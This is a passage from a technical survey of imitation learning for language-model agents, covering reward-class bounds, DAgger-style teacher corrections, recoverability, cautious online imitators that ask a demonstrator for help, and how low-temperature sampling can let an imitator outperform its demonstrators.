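To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through $m$ records once and keeps every intermediate set of weights. It answers each new question with a set picked at random. If the demonstrator is always correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's shortfall is at most

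$$\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log_2(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a million rules, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.04. The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones.

The number of rules is a serious obstacle in practice because the learner has to store a weight for each one. This is feasible for a million rules, but not for every setting of a neural network that scores answers. Such a network also has so many settings that the bound would be as useless as the one for policies. The approach therefore helps only where correctness is much simpler than behaviour. Joshi and colleagues hope for workable approximations, but leave open how well these would work in fine-tuning.

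### Why this is a weaker assumption

When the demonstrator is always correct, each policy in a small class can be replaced with the rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. This produces no more rules than there were policies. The rule made from the demonstrator's policy may be stricter than the true rule, but it accepts only correct answers, so a learner that satisfies it also satisfies the true rule. Every guarantee for small classes of rules therefore also holds for small classes of policies.

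The reverse does not hold, because one rule is compatible with a huge number of demonstrators. If each of 10 questions has three correct answers, a demonstrator might use any of the seven non-empty subsets of those answers on each question. Even if it always picks evenly within its subset, that gives $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, policies.

This comparison holds only for demonstrators that are always correct. A language model that samples its tokens gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so the rule made from its policy would accept nearly every answer. Keeping only the trajectories that pass the tests brings the data closer to the assumption of a correct demonstrator, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of tickets the demonstrator can solve.

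### Imperfect demonstrators and second attempts

For a demonstrator that is sometimes wrong, Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates, which lower a rule's weight without removing it. The learner now tries to match the demonstrator instead of being always right, and the gap is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score. The teacher that resolves 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified has a $\Delta$ of about 0.3, if every issue there has a correct fix. For a million rules and 10,000 records, the full bound is then about 0.4 instead of 0.04. With 313,000 records it would be about 0.07.

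Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that this slower rate is unavoidable if the learner gives one answer, but disappears if the learner may give two and the better one counts. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the demonstrator picks the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that gives one answer must learn which answer the demonstrator slightly prefers, which takes on the order of 10,000 records, as it would to detect a coin with the same bias. A learner with two attempts can give both answers, so it needs no records.

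A learner allowed one attempt can need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records to come within $\varepsilon$ of an arbitrary demonstrator, while a learner allowed two or more needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. With a million rules, 10,000 records and two attempts, the bound is 0.007, however poor the demonstrator. Further attempts help more slowly, since $k$ attempts divide the $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ term by $\log k$. Part of the gain comes from an easier target, because the learner's best attempt is compared with a single attempt by the demonstrator. That comparison suits coding agents well when a reliable test can pick out the patch that works, but a second attempt is of little use when nobody can tell which patch is better.

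### When the environment responds

These results treat the entire answer as one action, which is reasonable for a mathematical proof or an essay. An agent, however, acts, reads the response and acts again. Joshi and colleagues note that their results extend to environments that respond deterministically. The whole sequence of commands then counts as one answer. If the environment's behaviour is unknown, each candidate pairs a rule for success with a description of the environment.

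This extension covers only some agent work. In the moto repair, the agent found the right helper function only by searching the code. To write all seven commands in advance, it would have needed the relevant files in the question. The extension applies if the question includes the whole repository and the tools always respond in the same way. It does not apply if a test fails at random or a user answers follow-up questions, because the agent then needs a plan for each possible response, and a recorded trajectory shows only one of those plans.

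For random responses, Joshi and colleagues point to a 2007 algorithm by Syed and Schapire. It also reweights candidate rewards, and at each round finds the best policy for the weighted average. But it assumes that the learner knows the probability of every response, which a coding agent does not. A 2025 method by Moulin and colleagues applies to general decision processes, assuming that a known class contains the function that gives each action's long-run value. When Joshi and colleagues adapt its guarantee to single answers, the error falls only with the inverse fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The error bound also depends on the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which grows with the length of the answer. The fast single-answer rate therefore does not yet extend to agents in unpredictable environments.

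### Copying behaviour or matching its reward

Matching the demonstrator's reward can be easy even when copying its behaviour is impossible. Joshi and colleagues take the extreme case in which every answer is correct, so any policy earns full reward, even with no training records. But suppose there are $2m$ equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and the demonstrator has arbitrarily fixed one answer to each question. With $m$ records, at least half of the questions are new, and the learner can only guess what the demonstrator would answer. Any learner's average total variation distance from the demonstrator is therefore at least 1/4.

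For an agent that fixes bugs or proves theorems, maximizing reward is a better aim than copying the demonstrator's distribution, because a patch doesn't need to match the one a particular engineer would have written. Copying the distribution is the right aim when the user wants the demonstrator's behaviour itself, for example when an agent simulates typical customers so that a company can test its website. Real customers make mistakes, so a simulator that gave only the best answer to each question would not be realistic. Joshi and colleagues think such cases are rare in question answering, and would rather have a model describe a disagreement between people than voice one opinion at random.

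Copying is also safer when nobody can write down the whole goal. Suppose all the candidate rules concern only whether the tests pass. A patch that passes the tests but deletes the customer's backups would satisfy every rule, so a learner that relies on these rules has no reason to avoid it. The demonstrators never delete backups, so a learner that closely matches their trajectories will rarely do so either, even without a rule against it.

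The two aims are the ends of a scale. Because the learner of Joshi and colleagues can't identify the true rule in $\mathcal{R}$, it does nearly as well as a demonstrator under every rule for which that demonstrator is good enough. If $\mathcal{R}$ contained every possible reward between 0 and 1, matching the demonstrator on all of them would mean matching its distribution over trajectories. Adding rules about side effects, cost or style moves the learner towards copying, and the number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For most agents, an intermediate class seems best, one that covers what users care about but not the demonstrator's choice between `grep -n` and `grep -rn`.

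## What is gained when the demonstrator can correct the agent?

Recorded demonstrations rarely show what to do after a mistake, because good demonstrators make few. If the demonstrator is still available, the agent can attempt the task and ask what the demonstrator would have done at each point. Theory doesn't guarantee a general benefit from these corrections when the agent can represent the demonstrator's policy. In experiments, however, language-model agents that learned from such corrections have done somewhat better than agents that learned from demonstrations alone, and it isn't yet clear why.

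### The DAgger algorithm

The standard method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. The demonstrator completes some tasks, and the learner fits a policy to the records.
2. The learner attempts tasks with this policy.
3. For every situation the learner reached, the demonstrator says what they would have done there.
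4. The learner adds these answers to all the data collected so far and retrains on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, one keeps the policy that does best on validation tasks.

In the moto repair, a learner might open the backend code instead of the request handler. The demonstrator would then show how to recover from this mistake in its answer for the next turn, which a record of a repair without mistakes can't include.

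The demonstrator can also take some of the turns in step 2, because a poor early policy reaches many situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues allow any schedule in which the demonstrator's average share of the turns falls to zero over the rounds. In their experiments, letting the agent take every turn after the first round often worked best.

Retraining on all the data collected so far matters because each new policy changes which situations the learner meets next. Ross and colleagues treat this as a "no-regret" procedure, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy for all the situations met so far. It follows that at least one of the learned policies does about as well in the situations its own actions lead to. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, but a neural network's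 loss does not have this shape.

### Recoverability

The value of corrections depends on how much a mistake costs if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The largest such cost is the **recoverability parameter**,

$$\mu = \max_{h,\,y}\,\big[V(h) - Q(h, y)\big],$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are, as before, the demonstrator's expected remaining reward before and after an action. Here the learner may have chosen the action $y$, and the demonstrator then continues.

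Suppose the learner disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in its own attempts. Imagine that the learner starts each attempt and the demonstrator takes over after step $t$. Moving the handover one step later can lower the reward only if the learner disagrees at that step, and then by at most $\mu$. After $H$ such moves the learner acts alone, so

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H \varepsilon.$$

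In the earlier build example, an agent broke the program at 0.1% of steps, could never repair it and lost 368 of 1,000 points. If the demonstrator can repair any broken build in the next step, then $\mu = 1$. A learner that disagrees with this demonstrator at 0.1% of the steps in its own runs loses at most one point. Corrections cannot help with a permanent mistake, such as deleting a database that has no backup. In that case, $\mu$ can be as large as the whole reward.

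Foster and colleagues show that, for a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator, $n$ episodes labelled with the demonstrator's corrections give a performance gap of order $\mu H \log|\Pi|/n$.

### Why theory promises no general improvement

In the same setting, behaviour cloning with log loss has a bound of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn a point, then $R = H$, and the two bounds agree when $\mu = 1$. If the only reward is one point for passing the tests, DAgger's bound is worse unless $\mu$ is below $1/H$. Ignoring constants, DAgger therefore has the better bound on a 72-turn task only if no single mistake lowers the chance of passing by more than 1.4 percentage points.

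A better analysis of DAgger can't reverse this in general. In Foster and colleagues' two-policy problem, $\mu = 1$ and even learners that ask for corrections face a loss of order $H/n$. These learners can't ask about a rare situation that never comes up, even if they know exactly how the environment works. The corresponding lower bound for random demonstrators also covers such learners.

Corrections may still help in many cases, because these results assume realisability, concern policies that share parameters across steps, and show only that *some* problems gain nothing. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, corrections replace the factor $R$ in the bound with $\mu$. For 72 steps worth one point each and $\mu = 1$, this makes the bound up to 72 times smaller, ignoring logarithms.

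Choosing where to ask can help even more. Foster and colleagues add a situation to their two-policy problem that would reveal which policy the demonstrator follows. The demonstrator never goes there, and neither does DAgger, since it imitates the demonstrator. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks what to do can match the demonstrator after a few episodes. A coding agent might similarly set up a rare case in a scratch repository and ask the user how to handle it.

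### Software agents that learn from corrections

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the training tasks were 2,338 real GitHub issues with tests. In each of five rounds, they ran 512 tasks and chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn. The teacher's action became the training label for every turn, including those where the student acted.

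They compared DAgger with several alternatives, including **on-policy distillation**. In that method the student writes the whole attempt, and the teacher then scores every token by how much more or less likely it finds the token than the student does. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists public reports of its use in training Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

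| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

At the two student sizes, DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, and behaviour cloning by 4.4 and 6.4. Because 34 of the 500 tasks would not build, 3.9 points is 18 tasks out of 466, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two methods' results as independent. The similar gains over distillation at both sizes make chance a less likely explanation, and the 6.4-point gain over behaviour cloning is more than two standard errors.

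But the comparison with behaviour cloning isn't entirely fair. The students trained by behaviour cloning learned from 684 trajectories, all of which passed the tests. DAgger started from 2,560 trajectories and kept every one that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch worked. A separate comparison gave the 4B student the same number of training samples under both methods. On a fixed set of 100 tasks, behaviour cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%.

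It was also a cautious version of DAgger. The theorem requires the teacher's share of turns to approach zero, but the teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the other three. Even in the last round, the chance that the student took any given five turns in a row was about 1%, so it seldom got far off track before the teacher stepped in. A stricter test would let the student act for longer without the teacher.

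Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, use a simpler scheme. The student starts a software task, and a stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it. They fine-tune on the attempts that pass the tests, and conclude that effective training needs both demonstrations and on-policy data. Because the stronger model continues until it has produced a patch, the tests can show whether its recovery worked. DAgger's turn-by-turn labels don't show whether the teacher's advice would have succeeded. Li, Qiang and colleagues nevertheless got better results from turn-by-turn mixing than from takeovers, as the table shows.

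### How closely should training follow the student?

In DAgger, the student may have written the earlier turns, but the teacher writes the whole label for the current one. In on-policy distillation, the student also writes the current turn, and the teacher can only score each token given what the student has already written.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, varied the author of the earlier turns and the author of the current turn separately. The teacher in each case was a frozen copy of the student that had written guidance on general strategies and common mistakes. The tasks involved answering questions with tools (ToolQA), office work (OfficeBench), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B:

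| Earlier turns | Current turn | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

The DAgger-like combination of the student's history and the teacher's action had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 model-environment pairs. It beat training on the teacher's own histories by an average of 2.1 points. This is cleaner evidence for the value of corrections than the software experiment, because every method used the same number of examples per task. It also suggests that the benefit is modest, since training on the teacher's own histories had already raised Qwen3-8B's success rates by 32 to 65 points.

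The gain seems to come from practice at recovering from errors. Between 83 and 85% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, but only 14 to 19% of the teacher's did. When Gao and colleagues started the four versions of Qwen3-14B from the same faulty histories, the DAgger-like version corrected the error and completed the task most often.

Letting the student write the current turn as well gave the worst results in every setting. If the student has chosen the wrong file in its reasoning and written half of an edit command, the teacher's best continuation may still be a bad command. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% to 56% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of its command. A modest share of such examples still helped when mixed with the other kinds, especially late in training.

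### Learning from consequences without a teacher

An agent can get some of the benefit of interaction without a demonstrator who answers questions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues train a model to predict the outcomes of actions it tried in situations from the demonstrations, and then train it to imitate. In another version, which they call self-reflection, the model compares the outcomes of its own actions with the outcome of the demonstrator's, writes an explanation of why the demonstrator's action was better, and trains on both the explanation and the demonstrator's action.

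Both versions, self-reflection and predicting outcomes, beat plain imitation for all three models in all eight environments. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-reflection raised success at planning trips from 17.2% to 32.2%, and predicting outcomes raised success at online shopping from 47.3% to 58.6%. On the shopping task, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. Seeing the outcomes mattered, since the model's shopping score fell to 25.0% when it wrote explanations of the demonstrator's actions without trying any alternatives.

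These agents take only one step away from the demonstrator's path, so they never practice recovering from a long detour. Their gains suggest that part of what an agent learns by interacting is how the environment behaves.

### Corrections also pass on the teacher's mistakes

A teacher that labels the student's attempts can teach bad habits along with good ones. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving teachers a harmless, easily counted fault. When scoring a list of eight items, the teachers learned to stop one item early about 20% of the time, which the students almost never did beforehand.

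The change in the students' error rate depended on the training objective, though both objectives used the students' own attempts. Forward KL, which pulls the students towards what the teacher would write at each point, raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, scores what the students wrote and raised it by less than 0.05 points.

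A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose the student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. The student's log-odds of making the error, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then move at the rates

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left[\ln\tfrac{q}{1-q} - \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right], \qquad \text{forward KL: } 2\eta\,(q-p),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $p = 0.0007$ and $q = 0.2$, the rates are $0.008\eta$ and $0.4\eta$, so the push under forward KL is almost 50 times as strong. Under reverse KL, a student gets little feedback on something it hardly ever does. When Li, Jiang and colleagues gave reverse KL the gradient size of forward KL at the decisive token alone, the error transferred in both pairs of models they tried. The formula predicted the direction of the change well but not its speed.

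Reverse KL can delay a student from learning its teacher's error without preventing it. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs made the error about as often as the teacher. Qwen3 students that already made the error in 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. Tests that always take the most likely token missed the error in Qwen3, so developers should also check sampled outputs.

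DAgger fits the teacher's actions with log loss, which amounts to forward KL, so it presumably passes on both the teacher's faults and its good habits quickly. Reverse KL gives a student very little training signal toward actions it almost never takes, such as rereading a file after a failed edit, even if its teacher takes them often. This may be one reason why DAgger did better than on-policy distillation with small software agents.

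### What could explain the gains?

Correction may help when the student is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the teacher exactly, as is probably the case when the student has 4 billion parameters and the teacher has 30 billion. The DAgger bound, $\mu H\varepsilon$, still applies, because $\varepsilon$ can include errors that no amount of data would remove. Suppose the best possible student makes the wrong choice at 1% of 72 turns. The classical bound for behaviour cloning then allows the pass rate to fall by 72 percentage points. If any single mistake lowers the pass rate by at most 5 points once the teacher takes over, the DAgger bound is $0.05 \times 72 \times 0.01$, or 3.6 points. This advantage would shrink if the student's error rate is higher in its own attempts, which may be messier than the teacher's.

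Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which corrections help a lot. The demonstrator's first choice follows a pattern that takes many records to learn, but the right second step is easy to learn whatever the first one was. An imitator with fixed records has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn to recover at the second step. Which file a programmer opens first may be like this if the error message makes the next move obvious.

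*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) goes further by changing what the learner has to represent. Demonstrators may choose between `grep -n` and `grep -rn` by habit, which makes their policy complicated even though both commands are equally good. A value function, which gives the expected reward of each action, could ignore such habits. The paper's algorithm, OVI, works forward from the first step of the task. At each step, it collects situations reached by the policy learned so far and queries the demonstrator for an action in each. It then repeatedly finds the candidate value function that rates the learner worst relative to the demonstrator, and shifts the learner towards actions that this function rates highly. Once no candidate rates the learner much worse than the demonstrator, the true value function can't either.

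This works if the candidates include the demonstrator's true value function, even if the learner could never represent the demonstrator's policy. Viano and colleagues prove that fixed records are not enough for this, because the number needed can grow with the number of possible situations, even with two steps and two candidate value functions. They also show a limit to Joshi and colleagues' approach, which learns from candidate rules for correct answers. In tasks with two steps, knowing the exact reward rule is not enough for efficient learning, even with corrections, because the learner can't tell from the rule which first action leads to a rewarding situation.

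The guarantee for OVI is only of theoretical interest because the number of questions it requires grows like $H^5/\epsilon^4$, where $H$ is the number of turns and $\epsilon$ is the permitted performance gap. For 72 turns and a gap of 0.1, that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Their experiments also count against misspecification as the explanation for DAgger's success. On four simple control tasks, the demonstrator was a small network with 64 neurons per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two. So corrections alone did not make up for the learner's small size.

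The results for language models also suggest that misspecification is not the main reason for the gains. If it were, we would expect corrections to help the smallest students most, but the 8B software agent gained more over behaviour cloning than the 4B one. However, the 4B model was the better of the two before training, so size may not be the best guide here. Gao and colleagues used the same model as student and teacher and still found a benefit from corrections.

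Corrections can cure self-delusion, as in the two-box example. But the teacher of the software agents saw the same history as its students, so hidden information can't be the main reason either.

Correction may also help because earlier errors in a model's context can lead it to make more. When the demonstrator labels the student's faulty histories with competent actions, the student learns that good work can follow a mistake. The recovery tests of Gao and colleagues fit this explanation, but practice at repairing errors could also explain the results.

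The remaining explanations for this benefit are optimisation and data. The theorem for behaviour cloning assumes perfect training and is too loose to rule out large errors in networks of this size. In practice, most turns in a demonstration show the student something it can already do, while labels on its own attempts are concentrated on the situations it finds difficult.

Li, Qiang and colleagues measured how far the 4B student's predictions diverged from the teacher's on the student's own histories. With behaviour cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. They attribute the rise to situations that the demonstrations don't cover, but it could also be ordinary overfitting. One could check by measuring the divergence on new histories from the teacher, since lack of coverage wouldn't explain a rise there.

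Correction probably helps mainly because the training data then covers the student's own mistakes better. This is the only explanation that the controlled comparison and the recovery tests support directly. The experiments don't show how much of the remaining benefit comes from more data or from the student's limited size.

### When the world never restarts

All these methods let the agent try again. DAgger relies on a half-trained policy making mistakes, which is acceptable if the files can be restored afterwards, but not if the agent runs a live database or writes to real customers. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that learns during a single run with no restarts and asks for help when it is unsure.

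The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the posterior probability of each candidate, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the candidates and keeps the credible ones. A candidate is credible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of itself and everything ranked above it.
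3. It takes each action $a$ with the *lowest* probability that any credible candidate gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

In symbols, after history $h$ the imitator takes action $a$ with probability $\min_\pi \pi(a \mid h)$, where the minimum is over credible candidates, and asks for help with probability

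$$\theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \min_\pi \pi(a \mid h).$$

Take the earlier example of editors and testers. After three tickets that began with the tests, testers have a posterior probability of 0.87. With $\alpha = 0.01$, both candidates are still credible:

| | Editor | Tester | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Edit first | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 0.6 |

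Bayesian averaging would run the tests first with probability 0.82 and never ask the demonstrator. The cautious imitator asks 60% of the time. If the demonstrator keeps starting with the tests, the editor hypothesis stops being credible after six demonstrated tickets, and from then on the imitator behaves exactly like a tester and asks no more questions.

The imitator updates only on the demonstrator's actions, not its own, so it can't get stuck the way the slot-machine player did.

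### What the cautious imitator guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator remains credible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true demonstrator's prior probability. As long as it remains credible, the imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything that the demonstrator would never do.

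A short calculation extends this to unlikely events. Each action's probability, including the times the imitator asks the demonstrator, is at most $1 + \theta(h) \le 2$ times its probability under the demonstrator. An event within $t$ steps is therefore at most $2^t$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would cause a disaster within ten steps with probability one in a billion, the bound is about one in a million. The bound must also include an added $\alpha/w$ for the chance that the true demonstrator loses its credibility, so protection against very rare disasters needs a very small $\alpha$.

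For long runs, where $2^t$ is useless, Cohen and colleagues prove a different bound. It shows that an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does. But the bound is weak. In the editor and tester example, with a tester as the demonstrator, it is uninformative even for a single step unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-278}$.

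Their theorem on questions is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_t)^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must approach zero. The total number of questions could still be infinite, but over $T$ steps it can grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, $w = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 264 million, and the theorem guarantees fewer questions than steps only after that many steps. Cohen and colleagues call the strong dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

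In practice the imitator can do far better. In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The travel agent says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 531,441 candidate policies. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that somebody is getting these probabilities wrong.

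Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those. With equal priors, the theorem's bound for this example is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, which makes the chance of ever dropping the true demonstrator about one in 200 million. Such a small $\alpha$ can require little extra data. In the editor and tester example, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.01 to $10^{-14}$ raises the number of tickets needed from six to 31.

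### What the guarantees assume

The bounds on events assume that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. This fails when the demonstrator has information that the imitator lacks. Suppose that every day somebody randomly puts a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other, and tells only the demonstrator where the prize is. The imitator will learn from the history that the demonstrator opens each box half the time. It will then stop asking the demonstrator and find the frog on about half the days, although the demonstrator never does. Updating only on the demonstrator's actions stops the imitator from misleading itself, but the imitator still doesn't know where the prize is.

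Somebody also has to choose $\alpha$, which should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than $w$. But nobody knows $w$ in advance, and Cohen and colleagues give no general way to estimate it.

The most demanding assumption is that the true demonstrator is one of the candidates. In principle, the candidates could include every policy that a fast computer program can carry out, with shorter programs treated as more likely, but no one can compute with such a list. A practical version for language-model agents might use several fine-tuned models as the candidates, but the agent would then ask many unnecessary questions because the models differ in harmless choices of wording. For example, suppose that at each step we take the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, and these add up to 0.999. The agent then asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.001, which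 is about ten times in a task of 10,000 tokens.

Asking too few questions would be worse. Suppose the demonstrator never changes the payment system on a Friday, but every candidate model treats Fridays like other days. On the first Friday the models will agree, so the agent will go ahead without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a demonstrator will never be exactly right. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough if it also rarely causes the bad event, but they do not prove this.

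## Can an imitator do better than its demonstrators?

Most of the guarantees so far compare an imitator with its demonstrator and count a tie as success. Users would often prefer an agent that does better than the engineers it learned from, but exact imitation rules this out for a single decision. Suppose each training record comes from one of $k$ demonstrators, chosen at random. A perfect predictor then follows the average of their policies, $\bar\pi$. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so

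$$J(\bar\pi) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i).$$

On longer tasks, an imitator can do better than all its demonstrators by switching between them partway through, but a good predictor doesn't switch. Suppose one demonstrator gets the first half of every task right and the second half wrong, and another does the reverse, so neither ever succeeds. An agent that picked one of them at random for each half would succeed a quarter of the time. A good predictor follows one demonstrator throughout the task, so it never succeeds either.

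In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that, for single decisions, an agent that imitates its demonstrators exactly can't outperform the best of them. They also show that sampling at a low temperature can sometimes let the agent do better than that, without further training.

### Voting among demonstrators

Say there are ten equally common kinds of ticket, and three demonstrators each mishandle a different three of them:

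| Kinds of ticket | A | B | C | Model's probability of the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Wrong | Right | Right | 2/3 |
| 4–6 | Right | Wrong | Right | 2/3 |
| 7–9 | Right | Right | Wrong | 2/3 |
| 10 | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

Each demonstrator scores 70%. An agent that samples from the model's predictions also scores $0.9 \times \tfrac23 + 0.1 = 70\%$. But an agent that always takes the most likely action scores 100%, because it in effect follows the demonstrators' majority vote, which is right for every kind of ticket.

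Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves an agent gradually from sampling to voting. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of 2/3 becomes 4/5 and the agent scores 82%. At $\tau = 0.1$, it scores 99.9%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the policy that always takes the most likely action does so. This follows almost immediately from the definition of temperature, so the more important question is when the most likely action is the right one. They give two cases. In the first, a single demonstrator usually acts optimally but sometimes picks an action at random, and a low temperature removes the random picks. In the second, the demonstrators are specialists who each know one area and guess elsewhere.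 With ten specialists who each know a different tenth of the tickets, and five possible actions, the right action gets probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ and each wrong one gets 0.18. Always taking the most likely action therefore solves every ticket, while each specialist alone solves 28% of them.

Voting can't remove an error that most demonstrators share. Suppose A and B make the same mistake on tickets 1–3, and C makes its own on tickets 4–6. Each still scores 70%, and now the vote does too, because it corrects C's mistakes but not the ones A and B share. On tickets 1–3 the vote does worse than sampling, which would follow C a third of the time. Training a model on its own majority answer makes such errors hard to undo. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses a model that trains this way on one question in isolation, drawing 32 answers per round. If the model initially gives a particular wrong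 answer with at least 75% probability, that answer remains the majority for ten rounds with at least 98% probability.

The vote can also fail for agents that write commands, because it counts each exact wording separately. If 60% of demonstrators would open the right file but split equally among three different commands, each of those commands has a probability of 20%. If the other 40% would all use the same unhelpful command, that command wins.

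### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from the chess server Lichess. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating, then played against the chess program Stockfish.

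At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher scores about 95% against the weaker one. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed its training data in this way. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

The gain from lowering the temperature came largely from a few positions. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensibly and make their worst mistakes in different positions.

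Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In common positions, the moves varied less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets. Both successful models stopped near 1500, so the third might instead have reached the limit of what a small network can learn from written moves.

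### Later tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This result supports the idea that a low temperature removes noise, but it can't show that the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text, because nobody knows how well those people would have answered.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about them. They then trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, on texts by these experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

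Abreu and colleagues also describe a way to beat the demonstrators without a vote. The original limit assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have written about every situation. In reality, people write more about what they know. Suppose a database engineer and a web engineer each solve 90% of tickets in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each solves 60% overall. If each wrote 80% of the records in their own field, an agent that imitates the records exactly will solve $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain requires

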